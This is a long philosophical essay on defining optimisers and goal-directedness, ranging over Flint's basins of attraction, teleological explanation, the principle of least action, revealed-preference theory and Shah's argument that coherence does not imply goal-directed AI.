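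The author then found cases that the definition gets wrong. Someone might start a war to improve the world and make it much worse, and would still seem to be an optimiser, though a failed one. To include such cases, the author dropped the requirement that S do well on anything. But the looser definition also counts a laptop as an optimiser if it has a search program on its disk and has never been switched on. Another awkward case is an enormous collection of unrelated methods, one for every objective, with a switch for choosing among them. The switch makes the collection easy to retarget, but the author thought it probably shouldn't count as an optimiser.

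The post ends by defining an optimiser more loosely, as something that can do well on some objective "for a reason that generalizes". This definition no longer depends only on outcomes, because two systems could get the same results for different reasons. The author also doubts that the label matters much, since an alien drone that took over planets by reflex wouldn't be an optimiser under this definition but would be just as dangerous.

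### The bottle cap and the liver

In 2018, Daniel Filan offered two counterexamples to a simpler kind of outcome-based definition. On this definition, a system optimises an objective to the extent that the objective scores much higher than it would if the system were absent or acted randomly.

Filan's first example is the cap on a bottle of water. Without the cap, the water would probably evaporate or spill, so the definition implies that the cap is optimising for water staying in the bottle. Filan thought this was wrong, because the cap is just a rigid object, made by someone who wanted the water to stay in. He admitted that the example wasn't decisive, since one could decline to call something an optimiser when it is simpler to describe it as an object of a certain shape.

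Filan therefore added the example of his own liver, which is hard to describe in any simple way. Without it he couldn't stay alive or earn money, so his bank balance would be much lower. Given how the rest of his body works, it is also hard to think of anything else the liver could do that would make him much richer. The definition therefore implies that his liver is optimising his bank balance. It seems more accurate to say that it breaks down toxins and makes proteins and the chemicals he needs for digestion. Filan concluded that a better definition should refer to the algorithm a system runs internally.

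Flint excludes the capped bottle for two reasons. If the target set is all the states with the water inside, the basin is the same set, so the water isn't moving from a larger set to a smaller one. And a molecule moved outside has no tendency to go back in.

This works for the target that Flint chose, but we could choose another. If someone shakes a capped bottle of water and puts it down, the water will settle at the bottom and lie still. The still states are a small part of all the states with water in the bottle, and the water returns to them after every shake. Without the cap, much of it would spill. If the still states are the target, the capped bottle is an optimising system, and the cap is essential to it.

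The requirement can also exclude things people might want to include. Suppose a museum guard protects a painting but couldn't recover it if someone stole it. If the target is "the painting is on the wall", the basin is no larger than the target, just as with the bottle. The guard's work does count if the target also requires that there are no thieves in the building, because the guard deals with any thief who gets in.

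Flint responds to the liver example by arguing that we shouldn't expect to find a part of the system that does the optimising. The person and the rest of the economy together tend towards states in which that person has a lot of money. The liver is necessary for this, but Flint thinks asking whether it is the optimiser makes no more sense than asking whether a planet or its star is doing the orbiting.

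This avoids saying that the liver optimises income, but it doesn't answer Filan. He accepts that the liver is an optimiser, since it helps keep the body's chemistry steady, and denies only that it optimises his income. The test in *Optimizer* doesn't explain why the liver isn't optimising income, because removing the liver stops him earning, just as removing the robot stops the ball from getting over the wall.

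Disturbing the supposed target is a better test than removing the part. If a thief empties Filan's bank account, Filan might call the bank or take on extra work, but his liver won't respond. If he drinks a bottle of wine, his liver will break down the alcohol. Retargeting gives the same result, since persuading Filan to become a monk would end his pursuit of money but leave his body working. Flint's own ideas about disturbance and retargetability can therefore distinguish the liver from the person's decisions, as long as we apply them to the parts as well as the whole.

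### How small is a small target?

Flint's definition requires the target set to be small compared with the basin, so one needs a way to compare their sizes. Adam Gleave objected that one can make a basin as large as one likes. For example, one could add imaginary switches to the description of a system, each of which returns to zero at every step. Each switch doubles the number of starting states, but the target set stays the same size because all its switches are at zero. Twenty switches make the basin about a million times larger without changing the system itself.

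*Bridging expected utility maximization and optimization* (2022) answers that the set of possible states is part of an observer's map of the world. The observer has no reason to put imaginary switches on the map, so the problem doesn't arise. This is a fair answer to Gleave's version, but some real switches behave the same way. A computer that clears a million bits of memory when it starts up goes from any of 2^1,000,000 states to one. The guess in the square-root program occupies only 64 bits, so it has at most 2^64 possible starting values. If the share of states in the target measured the strength of optimisation, clearing the memory would count as far stronger optimisation than finding the square root.

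According to the same post, there is no standard way to measure the size of a set of states. For example, among square fields up to ten metres wide, those less than a metre wide take up a tenth of the range when measured by width, but a hundredth when measured by area. A reader suggested using entropy, a measure of uncertainty, but the authors replied that its value for continuous quantities depends on a similar choice of description.

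If size is measured by probability, a target that the system reliably reaches is very likely, and so isn't small. One would have to use the probability the target would have had without the optimiser, which again requires choosing a default distribution, with the same difficulty as before. A definition could avoid measuring size by requiring only that the basin contain the target set and at least one other state, but it would then exclude very little.

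Flint also says that the system should be physically closed and its states described down to the atoms. This causes trouble because the basic laws of mechanics are reversible, so two different states of a closed system never turn into the same state, and a large set of states can't shrink into a smaller one. When a ball comes to rest, information about where it started passes into the motion of molecules in the ground and the air. The ball converges on the bottom of the valley only in a description that leaves those molecules out.

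An observer therefore has to choose which variables to describe, as well as a target and a way of measuring size. Once the observer has chosen to describe the ball's position, for example, anyone can check whether it ends up at the bottom. But an observer who looks for variables that settle down can find convergence almost anywhere.

### Boring optimisers

Flint acknowledges that an optimising system is very close to what mathematicians call a dynamical system with an attractor, a set of states that the system approaches from nearby. A reviewer of *The ground of optimization* thought the definition added nothing to this, and that even its clause about disturbances was redundant. A basin is by definition the set of states from which the system goes to the target, so a system that is still in its basin after a disturbance will still get there.

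The reviewer is right about the square-root program, where overwriting the guess with 3 is the same as starting again from 3. A wall across the valley is different, because it changes where the ball will roll from a given position. If we treat the wall as part of the state, Flint's clause is redundant again, but the states then include valleys with walls, and from some of these the ball doesn't reach the bottom without the robot. The clause is little more than a reminder to consider such states.

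Attractors are also very common. *A new definition of optimizer* points out that bread in an unattended toaster ends up toasted or burnt however you arrange it, and that a rocket set to burn all its fuel ends up with none. Two chemicals that react to form a third tend to end up as only the third. The most awkward example is an animal starving in a place without food. Whatever it weighed at first, it becomes extremely thin, so by Flint's definition the animal and its surroundings are an optimising system for low body fat, even though the animal is desperately looking for food.

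Considering a wider range of disturbances resolves the case of the starving animal. If someone opens a gate to a field full of food, the animal will leave the supposed target as fast as it can, whereas the robot would carry the ball back to the bottom. This doesn't help with the toaster, which has no such opposing tendency.

*Defining optimization*, a web page on the search for a formal definition, counts simple attractors as optimisers but calls them boring and focuses mostly on agents. Flint's reviewer thought that agents needed a separate definition because they also learn. An agent can steer many different worlds towards its goal without knowing in advance which one it is in. The reviewer argued that without this requirement, a theory of the risks from optimisation would also have to cover pandemics and runaway global warming, which call for very different solutions.

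The charge of renaming is fair for Flint's basic definition. It is less fair for retargetability, because calling something an attractor doesn't by itself describe how the attractor would move if someone altered the system. *Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life* discusses robustness and retargetability in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by fixed rules, because such small examples may be easy enough to understand.

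### Convergence as an explanation

One answer to why the square-root program ended at 1.41421 is that it gets there from a wide range of starting guesses. This is better than answering "that's where it stopped", because it rules out a lucky first guess and would be false of the program that replays stored steps. On Woodward's account, however, an explanation should also show how the result could have been different. The statement about convergence mostly describes changes that would have made no difference, and it doesn't mention the 2 in the slope line, which determines where the guesses end up.

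We could answer more questions with a complete map of the basins, which would show that a guess of 3 leads to the positive root, a guess of 20 to the negative one and a guess of 25 to neither. But if someone makes the map by trying one guess after another, it is only a longer record of results. The program's update rule gives the whole map and also applies to programs that nobody has run. For a step size s, the guesses grow without bound when x² is greater than 2 + 1/(2s). With a step size of 0.001, the limit is about 22.4. Making the steps ten times larger would lower it to about 7.2, which no number of runs with the original step size alone would show.

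A tendency to converge can therefore help explain why a particular run ended where it did, but not why the system converges. Saying that it converges because it has a tendency to is circular, like the student's answer about opium. The square-root program converges because each pass moves the guess towards the root by an amount that shrinks as the guess gets closer.

People can use a tendency they can't explain. A forester who knows only that a hazel sprouts again after being cut can harvest wood from the same stump for decades. But the forester can't tell from the record of cuttings whether a hazel will also sprout after a fire. To find out, the forester would have to burn one or learn which part of the stump the new shoots grow from.

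## Can a future outcome explain a present event?

People often explain an event by what it leads to. They say that the heating comes on to bring the room back to 20 degrees, that a thirsty woman gets up to fetch a glass of water, or that prices move because the market is heading for an efficient state. Philosophers call these explanations teleological. According to *Teleology and the Concepts of Causation* (1990), Christian Wolff coined the word "teleology" in 1728 for the part of natural philosophy that explains the ends or purposes of things.

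Causes come before their effects, but the room reaches 20 degrees only after the heating has come on. Thomas Aquinas considered this objection in the thirteenth century, in a passage that Robert Pasnau quotes. It says that an end can't be a cause, because a cause comes first and an end comes last.

Sometimes the goal is never reached. If the pipes have frozen, the woman won't get any water. She still went to the kitchen to fetch some, but there is no future glass of water that could have caused her to go. Matthew Tugby, in *Teleology* (2024), thinks such cases remove the worry about backward causation. A knife can have the function of cutting even if it never cuts anything, so describing its function can't imply that a future cut affects the present. Tugby is right, but it remains unclear what an explanation that cites a goal or function does refer to.

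### The cat at the mousehole

Israel Scheffler raised the problem of the missing goal-object in *Thoughts on Teleology* (1959), and Richard Taylor had made a similar point in 1950. Both were criticising theories that define goal-directed behaviour by its success in reaching a result despite disturbances, much as Flint later defined optimising systems. Tugby's *The property of goal-directedness* (2024) retells Scheffler's example of a cat that crouches in front of a mousehole from which nothing emerges. The cat's crouching is consistent with waiting for either a mouse or a bird.

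Tugby doubts that anyone will find a formula that identifies the cat's goal from what it would have done, though he doesn't rule one out. If a mouse had appeared, the cat would have chased it, but it would also have gone after a bowl of cream, and it isn't crouching there for cream. It might also be waiting for a mouse and still not chase one, because its owner puts down some salmon at the moment the mouse appears. Adding "unless something gets in the way" would reduce the claim to saying that the cat will catch the mouse unless something stops it, which is true of any cat and any mouse.

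The bowl of cream is less of a problem if we ask what keeps the cat at the hole. The cat will presumably leave if someone blocks the hole while it watches, but stay if someone throws away the cream in the fridge. These tests work even if no mouse appears, because they concern what the crouching depends on now. A teleological explanation must also identify what the crouching depends on now if it is to avoid relying on the future.

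### Feedback

A system's present error may explain behaviour that seems directed at a future outcome. In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) called behaviour teleological if the gap between a system's current state and its goal controls what it does next. In negative feedback, the system acts to reduce this gap. A target-seeking torpedo works this way, whereas a gun doesn't correct the bullet's course after firing it. They thought that scientists had rightly rejected causes that come after their effects, but had wrongly given up the idea of purpose too.

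If a thermostat is set to 20 degrees and its sensor reads 18, the difference switches the heating on. This difference exists before the heating starts, and it would exist even if the boiler were broken. The present difference and the circuit that responds to it therefore explain the heating.

Rosenblueth and colleagues used the example of a person lifting a glass of water. The person chooses to bring the glass to their mouth but doesn't choose which muscles to contract, and the movement follows automatically. In patients with damage to the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain, the hand swings more and more widely as the glass approaches the mouth, and the water spills. A machine that overcorrects when following a moving light can miss its target in the same way. Rosenblueth and colleagues therefore suggested that the cerebellum's main function is to control feedback in purposeful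 movements. This is far more informative than the observation that people usually manage to drink, because it accounts for a particular way of failing and suggests where to look for the fault.

Feedback explains less well why the woman got up from her desk. Rosenblueth and colleagues thought that a system needs signals from its goal at some point to reach it, but no signal from the water reached her at her desk, and none could have if the pipes were empty. The thermostat compares the present temperature with a setting, and it doesn't receive a signal from its goal either, since the room isn't yet at 20 degrees.

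### What the goal requires

In *The Explanation of Behaviour* (1964), Charles Taylor proposed that an explanation is teleological if the behaviour occurs because a goal requires it. Such an explanation relies on a law that whenever the system and its surroundings are in a state where goal G requires behaviour B, B occurs. The law mentions a goal, but whether the goal requires B is a fact about the present. If a room is at 18 degrees on a cold night, only heating will raise it to 20, and this is true even if the boiler is about to fail.

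If the only water is in the kitchen, the woman's goal requires her to walk there. If there is a full bottle on her desk, it requires her to reach for the bottle. The law therefore predicts that she will act differently today than she always has, which a summary of her past movements wouldn't predict.

The law fails when the system has the wrong information. If someone holds a candle under the thermostat's sensor in a cold room, the heating goes off and the room stays cold. If someone hides a bottle of water behind the woman's curtain, she still walks to the kitchen. Taylor could account for the bottle because he described the surroundings of an action as the agent sees them. We can't say the same of the thermostat unless we credit it with a view of the room. Its wiring explains both why the law usually holds and why the candle makes it fail, so the law is only a by-product of the wiring.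 Taylor thought that experiments would have to settle whether the laws of human and animal behaviour also follow from more basic, non-teleological ones.

### Past effects

In *Functions* (1973), Larry Wright explained a thing's function by its history. On his account, a thing's function is to do Z if it is there because it does Z, and Z is a result of its being there. If earlier things of the same kind did Z and so helped bring about the present one, this explanation doesn't require a later event to cause an earlier one. Natural selection is the best-known example of such a history.

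Many thermostats contain a two-metal strip that bends as it warms and breaks a circuit. Manufacturers kept fitting these strips because earlier ones had switched the heating on and off at about the right temperatures. Their past success explains why a thermostat contains a strip, even if the strip is faulty, but it doesn't explain why the heating came on at six this evening.

The woman may go to the kitchen when she is thirsty because earlier trips got her water and the habit lasted. That history is the same even though the pipes are frozen today. But if she works out that there must be a tap behind a certain door in an unfamiliar office, going through it is just as much an attempt to get water, and no earlier trip through that door explains it.

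Christopher Boorse objected to Wright's definition in 1976 with the example of a leaking gas hose in a laboratory. Anyone who tries to repair the hose breathes in the gas and passes out, so the leak continues. The leak is there because it knocks people out, and knocking them out is a result of its being there. Wright's definition therefore makes knocking people out the leak's function, which seems wrong. The leak has still lasted because of its effects, so a thing can persist in this way without having a purpose, and we can explain why it persists without citing one.

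### A goal set in advance

Aquinas answered the objection that an end comes last, and so can't be a cause, by saying that it comes last in execution but first in the agent's thoughts. The woman thinks of the water, wants it and believes there is some in the kitchen before she gets up. Her desire and belief explain her walk as ordinary causes. They are the same whether or not the tap works, and changing them changes what she does. If a neighbour tells her that the pipes have frozen, she might go to a shop instead.

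According to Tugby, the philosopher Frederick Adams proposed in 1979 that the position of a thermostat's dial represents the thermostat's goal. Tugby thinks this is probably only a metaphor taken from minds. A representation must be about something, which may not exist, and he doubts a simple machine can have such states. He also suspects that the idea of being about something already involves goals, in which case it couldn't help explain what a goal is.

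Whether the dial literally represents anything matters less for explaining the heating. If someone turns it from 20 to 22, the same circuit will bring the room to 22 degrees. The dial's position is also distinct from the result, since someone can turn the dial while the boiler is off without changing the room's temperature. These facts aren't enough to show that the dial represents a temperature, though. The same is true of the magnets under the table of iron balls, and few people would say that they represent the balls' destination.

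These accounts can all be true of one thermostat. Its present error explains why the heating came on at six, the dial setting explains why it will go off at 20 degrees rather than 22, and the history of the design explains why the strip is there. The woman's desire and belief explain most of what she does, and feedback guides her hand once she has found the glass.

### Hearts, pumps and kidneys

Carl Hempel asked in 1959 whether a thing's function could explain why it is there. Hearts circulate the blood, and vertebrates need their blood to circulate, so perhaps this is why vertebrates have hearts. Cummins (1975), in *Functional Analysis*, sets out Hempel's version of the argument, which for the heart runs as follows:

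1. This animal is working properly in its usual surroundings.
2. It can work properly there only if its blood circulates.
3. If it had a heart, its blood would circulate.
4. Therefore, it has a heart.

The conclusion doesn't follow, because something other than a heart could circulate the blood. It would follow if the third step were that the blood would circulate only if the animal had a heart, but that is false, since surgeons can use artificial pumps.

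Ernest Nagel defended the stronger premise with the example of chlorophyll. As far as anyone knew, green plants couldn't photosynthesise without it, so one could infer its presence from the photosynthesis. Cummins replied that this doesn't help with hearts. He also argued that restricting the claim to animals that no surgeon has altered wouldn't be enough. A healthy person can manage without their left kidney because they also have a right one, yet the left kidney still has the function of removing waste from the blood.

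Hempel's argument can establish at most that something circulates the blood. Similarly, if a house stays at 20 degrees all winter, we can infer that something heats it, but not whether it has a gas boiler, a heat pump or a stove. Outcome-based definitions deliberately put houses with any of these heaters in the same class. This is useful for comparing how well the houses stay warm, but it can't explain why one has a stove and another a boiler.

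Cummins argued that even if we could deduce that an animal has a heart from the fact that its blood circulates, we wouldn't have explained why it has one. Similarly, we can work out a building's height from the length of its shadow, but the shadow doesn't explain the height. He accepted that we can explain a sundial's pointer by saying that it tells the time if someone put it there for that purpose, but the cause is then the maker's belief that it would tell the time. If the pointer is instead a piece of a ruined building that fell onto a mosaic, the fact that it tells the time doesn't explain how it got there, even if local people have used it as a sundial for centuries.

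Cummins concluded that a part's function helps to explain what the larger system does, not why the part is there. For example, the heart explains why blood circulates. He was right that a heart's own pumping can't have put it there. Wright could answer that the pumping of earlier hearts helped their owners to survive and have offspring with hearts. But to explain why the offspring have hearts instead of some other pump, this history must also include the alternatives their ancestors had, which the function alone doesn't specify.

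### Cohen, Elster and the factory

Social scientists often know even less about such histories. G. A. Cohen defended functional explanations in *Karl Marx's Theory of History* (1978). Marx, on Cohen's reading, held that a society has a particular economic structure because that structure helps its productive powers to grow. Cohen argued that such explanations rest on what he called consequence laws:

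If F would bring about E, then F occurs.

Suppose shoe factories grow whenever larger ones would make shoes more cheaply. The savings come after the growth, but even before any factory expands, it is true that larger ones would save money. Cohen took this earlier fact to explain the growth, so nothing in the future has to act on the past.

Cohen thought people could have good reason to believe a consequence law without knowing how it works. People knew that striking a match lights it before they knew the chemistry, and naturalists before Darwin could reasonably believe that animals have useful features because they are useful. A fuller account of why factories became larger might later show that owners had planned it, or that small factories had gone bankrupt. Cohen called such an account an elaboration, and thought an explanation without one could be correct but incomplete.

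Jon Elster replied in a 1980 review and in *Marxism, Functionalism, and Game Theory* (1982) that social scientists need the mechanism. One of his reasons was that a law relating consequences to events might hold because some third factor produces both. For example, a government might build railways, which would make large factories cheaper to run, and separately order small factories to merge because large ones are easier to tax. Factories would then grow wherever larger ones would save money, as the consequence law predicts, but the savings would not cause the growth. Elster wanted to know how a practice's benefits keep it going, preferably through the choices of individuals.

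Cohen answered that people making ordinary causal claims can also mistake two effects of a common cause for a cause and its effect, and that researchers can often rule this out without knowing the mechanism. In the factory example, the government could impose a charge that cancels the savings from size. If factories then stopped growing, that would support Cohen's law, while continued mergers would count against it. On Woodward's account of explanation, an experiment like this could show that the prospective savings matter before anyone knew whether planning or bankruptcy was responsible.

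This supports Cohen on the general point, because a consequence law doesn't need to include a mechanism to explain something. Elster has the stronger argument about Marx's theory, because a historian can't change how an economic structure would affect productivity and see whether the structure survives. There have been few transitions from one kind of economy to another, and they differ in many ways besides productivity, so evidence about who acted, and why, is one of the few ways to rule out a common cause.

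### A ball thrown into the air

Physics has principles that seem to give the future a larger role. In 1662, Pierre de Fermat showed that one can calculate how light bends when it enters water by assuming it takes the quickest path. *The principle of least action and teleological explanation in physics* (Glick, 2023) repeats Richard Feynman's comparison with a lifeguard, who reaches a swimmer sooner by running further along the beach before swimming, because running is faster. A lifeguard can plan the route, but Feynman asked how light could find the quickest one, and whether it smelled the nearby paths to compare them.

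The principle of least action extends this kind of reasoning to moving bodies. Suppose someone throws a ball straight up and catches it at the same height two seconds later. If the ball has mass m and height y above the hand, its action is its kinetic energy minus its potential energy, added up over the two seconds:

S = ∫ (½mẏ² − mgy) dt, from t = 0 to t = 2

Here ẏ is the ball's velocity and g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.8 metres per second squared. We set y to 0 at the start and after two seconds, then compare the paths that join these two endpoints.

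One set of candidate paths is y = ht(2 − t), where h is the greatest height in metres. For a ball of one kilogram, the action of such a path is (4/3)(h² − 9.8h). This is −27.2 joule-seconds when h is 3, about −32.0 when h is 4.9, and −30.4 when h is 6. A higher path has more potential energy, which lowers the action, but it also requires more speed, which raises the action. Within this set, the action is lowest when h is 4.9 metres.

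To compare every possible path, we can add to the path y any variation η(t) that is zero at both ends. The action changes by

−m ∫ (ÿ + g)η dt + ½m ∫ η̇² dt

where ÿ is the acceleration along the original path. For a small variation, the second part is much smaller than the first. The action is stationary if the first part is zero for every possible η, which requires ÿ = −g. This is Newton's law for a ball under gravity. The second part is never negative, so in this case the stationary path is also the path of least action.

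We can get the same path from Newton's law without mentioning the catch. If the ball leaves the hand at 9.8 metres per second, its height above the hand after t seconds is 9.8t − 4.9t² metres, which equals 4.9t(2 − t). Using only the starting height and velocity, we can predict that the ball will be back at the hand after two seconds.

The least-action calculation doesn't predict this, because the ball's position after two seconds was one of its inputs. If we had set that position at 3 metres up, the calculation would have given a different path, with a starting velocity of 11.3 metres per second. The ball doesn't steer towards the hand either. If the person is on a high balcony and misses the catch, the ball will be about 6 metres below the hand half a second later, and if someone knocks it sideways, it won't correct its course. Glick likewise treats both ends of light's path as premises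 and asks only why the light took this path between them.

Given the two ends, the calculation adds information about the path between them. It predicts that the ball will rise 4.9 metres, which a camera could check. The action is also a fixed function that physicists write down before they see the path, unlike an objective made to fit the pattern of a broken plate. The action scores whole paths between chosen ends, so we cannot infer from a good score whether the ball tends to reach one end rather than another.

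### Whether least action explains the path

Pierre Louis Maupertuis, who proposed an early version of the principle of least action in 1744, thought it worthy of a Supreme Being. Veldman (2023), in *Mathematizing Metaphysics*, argues that this teleological view of physics failed because nobody could model it coherently in mathematics, not because a philosophical argument or an experiment refuted it. The modern principle doesn't support the idea that nature minimises action either, because it requires the action only to be stationary, not necessarily minimal. For example, when a weight bounces on a spring for more than half a cycle, some nearby paths between the same endpoints have a lower action than the path it takes.

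Some physicists see nothing further to explain. Lagrange, who made the principle of least action central to mechanics, regarded it as a consequence of the laws of mechanics. Yourgrau and Mandelstam (1968) thought the choice between it and an equation like Newton's was purely a matter of convenience.

According to Glick, Yemima Ben-Menahem argued in 2018 that quantum theory explains the principle without teleology. In Feynman's version of the theory, every path between two points contributes to the probability of travelling from one to the other. Each contribution has a phase, like a position in a wave's cycle, equal to the path's action divided by the reduced Planck constant, about 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. Paths close to the one with stationary action have almost the same phase and reinforce one another, while the others tend to cancel out. For the one-kilogram ball, a path that peaks one centimetre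 too high differs in phase from the stationary-action path by about 10³⁰ radians.

Glick isn't persuaded that this settles the matter. The paths run through an abstract space of possible configurations, and Feynman seems to have treated them as a device for making predictions, so it isn't clear that any physical interference occurs. One of the questions in *Metaphysics of the Principle of Least Action* (2015) is whether such merely possible paths are real. Glick adds that any correct quantum theory would have to agree with the principle for large objects, and that this agreement alone doesn't show which explains the other.

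Glick proposes instead that the principle of least action explains by constraint, an idea from Marc Lange (2016). Lange's example is the conservation of energy, which could be a coincidence, with each force just happening to conserve energy, or a constraint that limits what forces there could be. If it is a constraint, energy would still be conserved if the forces were different. Glick argues that least action may be a constraint too, because it survived the change from Newton's mechanics to Einstein's. He calls such an explanation non-causal but not teleological in the usual sense, since the ball's final position needn't be good for anything.

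The principle's survival is some evidence for this view, though in its simple form the principle covers only conservative forces such as gravity. Because of air resistance, a real ball departs slightly from the calculated path of stationary action unless the calculation includes the air molecules. Glick treats whether the principle is a constraint as a question for physics. Even if it is a constraint, it explains why the ball took that path between the throw and the catch, but not why the ball was caught.

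A juggler who wants the ball back after two and a half seconds can use that time to calculate that it must leave the hand at 12.25 metres per second. The juggler's plan explains the speed of the throw. The later catch doesn't cause it, since the throw will be just as fast if the juggler drops the ball.

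## When does a goal inferred from behaviour predict anything new?

We can't observe a goal directly, so we infer it from behaviour, as when we conclude that a dog scratching at the door wants to go out. The inference is useful if it lets us correctly predict something about the dog that we couldn't have predicted from a list of its past movements. But one way of inferring goals fits any behaviour, so it doesn't help us predict anything.

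### A utility function for every history

The trick that made the dropped plate a perfect optimiser also works for whole histories. Let h* be any history, meaning a complete record of what a system did and what happened around it. Define a utility function on histories as follows:

U(h) = 1 if h = h*, and U(h) = 0 for every other history h

The actual history, h*, scores 1 and every other history scores less, so the actual history is the best possible one by this function. The proof doesn't depend on any fact about the system.

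Suppose a driver has turned left at ten junctions in a row and is approaching another. One function assigns 1 to the history in which the driver turns left again, and a second assigns 1 to the history in which the driver turns right. Both fit the first ten turns perfectly, so those turns give us no reason to prefer either function. We may well expect another left turn, but only because we assume the pattern will continue.

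Rohin Shah (2018), in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, used a version of this result against an argument about AI. The argument is that people couldn't expect to catch a far more intelligent system making inconsistent choices that left it worse off, so they should model it as maximising expected utility. Many people think such maximisers are dangerous. Shah objected that every policy maximises expected utility for some utility function, including the policies of harmless systems. To show this, he used a function that awards a point whenever the system takes the action its policy prescribes, given everything that has happened so far.

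Shah's version has a small flaw, because it adds up points over time and a robot can sometimes score more by departing from its policy. Suppose the policy is to work until the third step and then switch off. If the robot stayed on instead, it would lose one point at that step but could collect many more later. U avoids this by scoring the history as a whole.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem doesn't rule out such functions. As Shah points out, most of its conditions concern gambles. In a world without chance, they require only that preferences be transitive, meaning that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. An observer who sees only which history a system chose can always satisfy this condition by ranking that history first.

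AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* restates Shah's conclusion in terms of physical expectations. Some ways of behaving don't put humanity at risk, so a concept of goal-directedness that fits all behaviour can't imply a risk by itself.

### Which objectives to allow

One reply is to restrict the objectives an observer may propose. Suppose a woman pays a penny to swap her plum for a pear, another to swap the pear for an apple, and a third to swap the apple for the original plum. If her utility can depend on the whole history, she may enjoy swapping. But if it depends only on the fruit and money she has at the end, and more money is always better, no utility function fits, because each swap should have left her better off, yet she ends up with the same plum and three fewer pennies.

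The restricted claim has content because behaviour like hers would refute it, but the restriction still needs support. If the woman sells fruit for a living, we have a reason to adopt the restriction before watching her, since dealers who lose money on every round of trading go out of business. We have no such reason if she is playing shop with her children.

The dispute over Shah's argument is partly about which restriction suits AI systems. AI Impacts interprets Shah's "goal-directed" as something like behaving similarly across situations and accumulating resources. A system that flops around doesn't qualify, even though it achieves some exact history of flopping. Predicting that a system will be goal-directed in this sense requires evidence about how people build it or what its training rewards, and the existence of a utility function can't provide that evidence.

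### What shoppers reveal

Economists have worked out in detail what one such restriction implies. In the theory of revealed preference, which Paul Samuelson introduced in 1938, a shopper's purchases show what they prefer among the things they could have afforded. The restriction is that the shopper's utility depends only on the quantities they buy, that more is better, and that their tastes don't change between trips.

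Suppose that on trip t the prices are p_t and the shopper buys the bundle x_t. If another bundle x_s would have cost no more at those prices, the shopper has revealed that x_t is at least as good as x_s. If x_s would have cost less, x_t must be strictly better, because the shopper could have bought x_s and spent the change on more of everything. Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that a finite record of purchases fits some utility function that increases with more of everything if and only if the record contains no cycle of these comparisons that includes a strict one. He also proved that if any such function fits the record, then so does one with extra quantities that never become more valuable as the shopper gets more. Purchases alone therefore can't refute the assumption that returns diminish.

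When an apple costs 1 and a pear costs 2, a shopper buys one apple and two pears for 5. Two apples and one pear would have cost only 4, so the first bundle must be strictly better for the shopper. When the prices change to 2 for an apple and 1 for a pear, the shopper buys two apples and one pear for 5, although one apple and two pears would have cost 4. The second bundle must now be strictly better, but no utility function of the permitted kind can rank each bundle above the other.

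Afriat's condition also gives a held-out prediction. Suppose we have seen only the first trip, and we know that the shopper will spend 5 at the new prices. If they buy a apples, they can afford 5 − 2a pears. They could still buy the old bundle for 4, so they must prefer the new one. The condition then requires that the new bundle was too expensive on the first trip, when it would have cost a + 2(5 − 2a) = 10 − 3a. This is more than 5 only if a is less than 5/3, so buying two apples would contradict the prediction. If the shop sells parts of apples, the shopper could buy any amount up to 2.5, so the first purchase excludes a third of the possible choices.

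This is a real prediction, though a loose one, and it depends on the observer having ruled out changes of taste. If the shopper could have started to like apples overnight, the second trip would not contradict the inferred goal.

In *Who Is (More) Rational?* (2014), Syngjoo Choi, Shachar Kariv and colleagues tested the condition on 1,182 adults from a panel of Dutch households. In each of 25 rounds, a participant divided a budget between two accounts, each equally likely to be the one that paid out. The exchange rate between the accounts varied from round to round, which made it possible for budgets to cross. If budgets never cross, no set of choices can violate the condition.

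They scored consistency by how far the budgets would have to shrink to remove every contradiction. A perfectly consistent person scores 1. The apple and pear shopper would score 0.8, because each rejected bundle cost four-fifths of what the shopper spent. The participants averaged about 0.88, so their budgets needed to shrink by about 12% on average. A score one standard deviation higher was associated with 15–19% more household wealth, even after adjusting for several other differences between households.

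The score therefore predicts something outside the experiment, but it doesn't identify anyone's goal. A participant who takes large risks by always putting everything into the cheaper account scores 1, and so does one who avoids risk entirely by always arranging to receive the same amount from either account. To predict what either will do next, we have to fit a particular utility function to some of their choices and test it on the rest.

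Amartya Sen doubted that consistency explains people's choices, even when they are consistent. In *Rational Fools* (1977), he complained that a consistent egoist and a consistent altruist both count as maximising their own utility when utility is inferred from their choices. For instance, two people with identical bank statements might each give £50 a month to a charity, one to help its patients and the other to impress the neighbours. If the charity stopped publishing its donors' names, the second person might stop giving, but a utility function defined only on money spent and donated would not predict this.

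Sen also doubted that we can recognise inconsistency from choices alone. In *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993), he imagined a dinner guest who declines the last apple in the bowl out of politeness but would take one if there were two. These choices seem contradictory because the second apple reverses the guest's choice between an apple and nothing, but they make sense once we know that the guest thinks it rude to take the last one.

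We can restore consistency by treating "taking the last apple" and "taking an apple and leaving another" as different options. But if we can divide options as finely as we like, no two choices ever involve the same options, so no behaviour is inconsistent and every history again fits some utility function. Whether to separate these options depends on what the guest cares about, which we were supposed to infer from the choices.

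### What a goal costs in bits

Yudkowsky proposed a test that allows any objective but counts the length of its description against it. According to *Measuring Optimization Power*, telling someone what a mind wants, and how powerful it is, should let them shorten their description of what happens by more than the length of the message. We use some of the evidence to infer the goal and some to infer how good the system is at achieving it. We must then be able to predict enough of the remaining evidence to more than make up for what we used, which leaves what he calls an "epistemic profit".

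Suppose an animal leaves a maze by one of four exits on each of 100 trials. A plain list takes two bits per trial, or 200 bits. Now suppose that it left by the exit with the food on 95 trials, that the recipient knows where the food was each time, and that stating the rule "goes to the food" takes 20 bits. That figure is an assumption, but the cost of the exceptions follows from counting:

- the number of exceptions, from 0 to 100: log₂ 101 ≈ 6.7 bits
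- which five trials they were, out of 75,287,520 possible sets of five: 26.2 bits
- which of the other three exits the animal used each time: 5 × log₂ 3 ≈ 7.9 bits

The total is about 61 bits, a saving of 139. Using the function U saves no bits here, because picking out the one history that scores 1 takes as many bits as listing it.

If the food was always at exit A, however, the rule "goes to exit A" has the same five exceptions. It mentions only an exit, so suppose it takes 5 bits. The total falls to about 46 bits, so the description is shorter without the goal. Yudkowsky's example is a coin that always lands heads. Saying that the coin wants to land heads adds nothing to saying that it always does. He therefore also requires that no better description be available without a goal.

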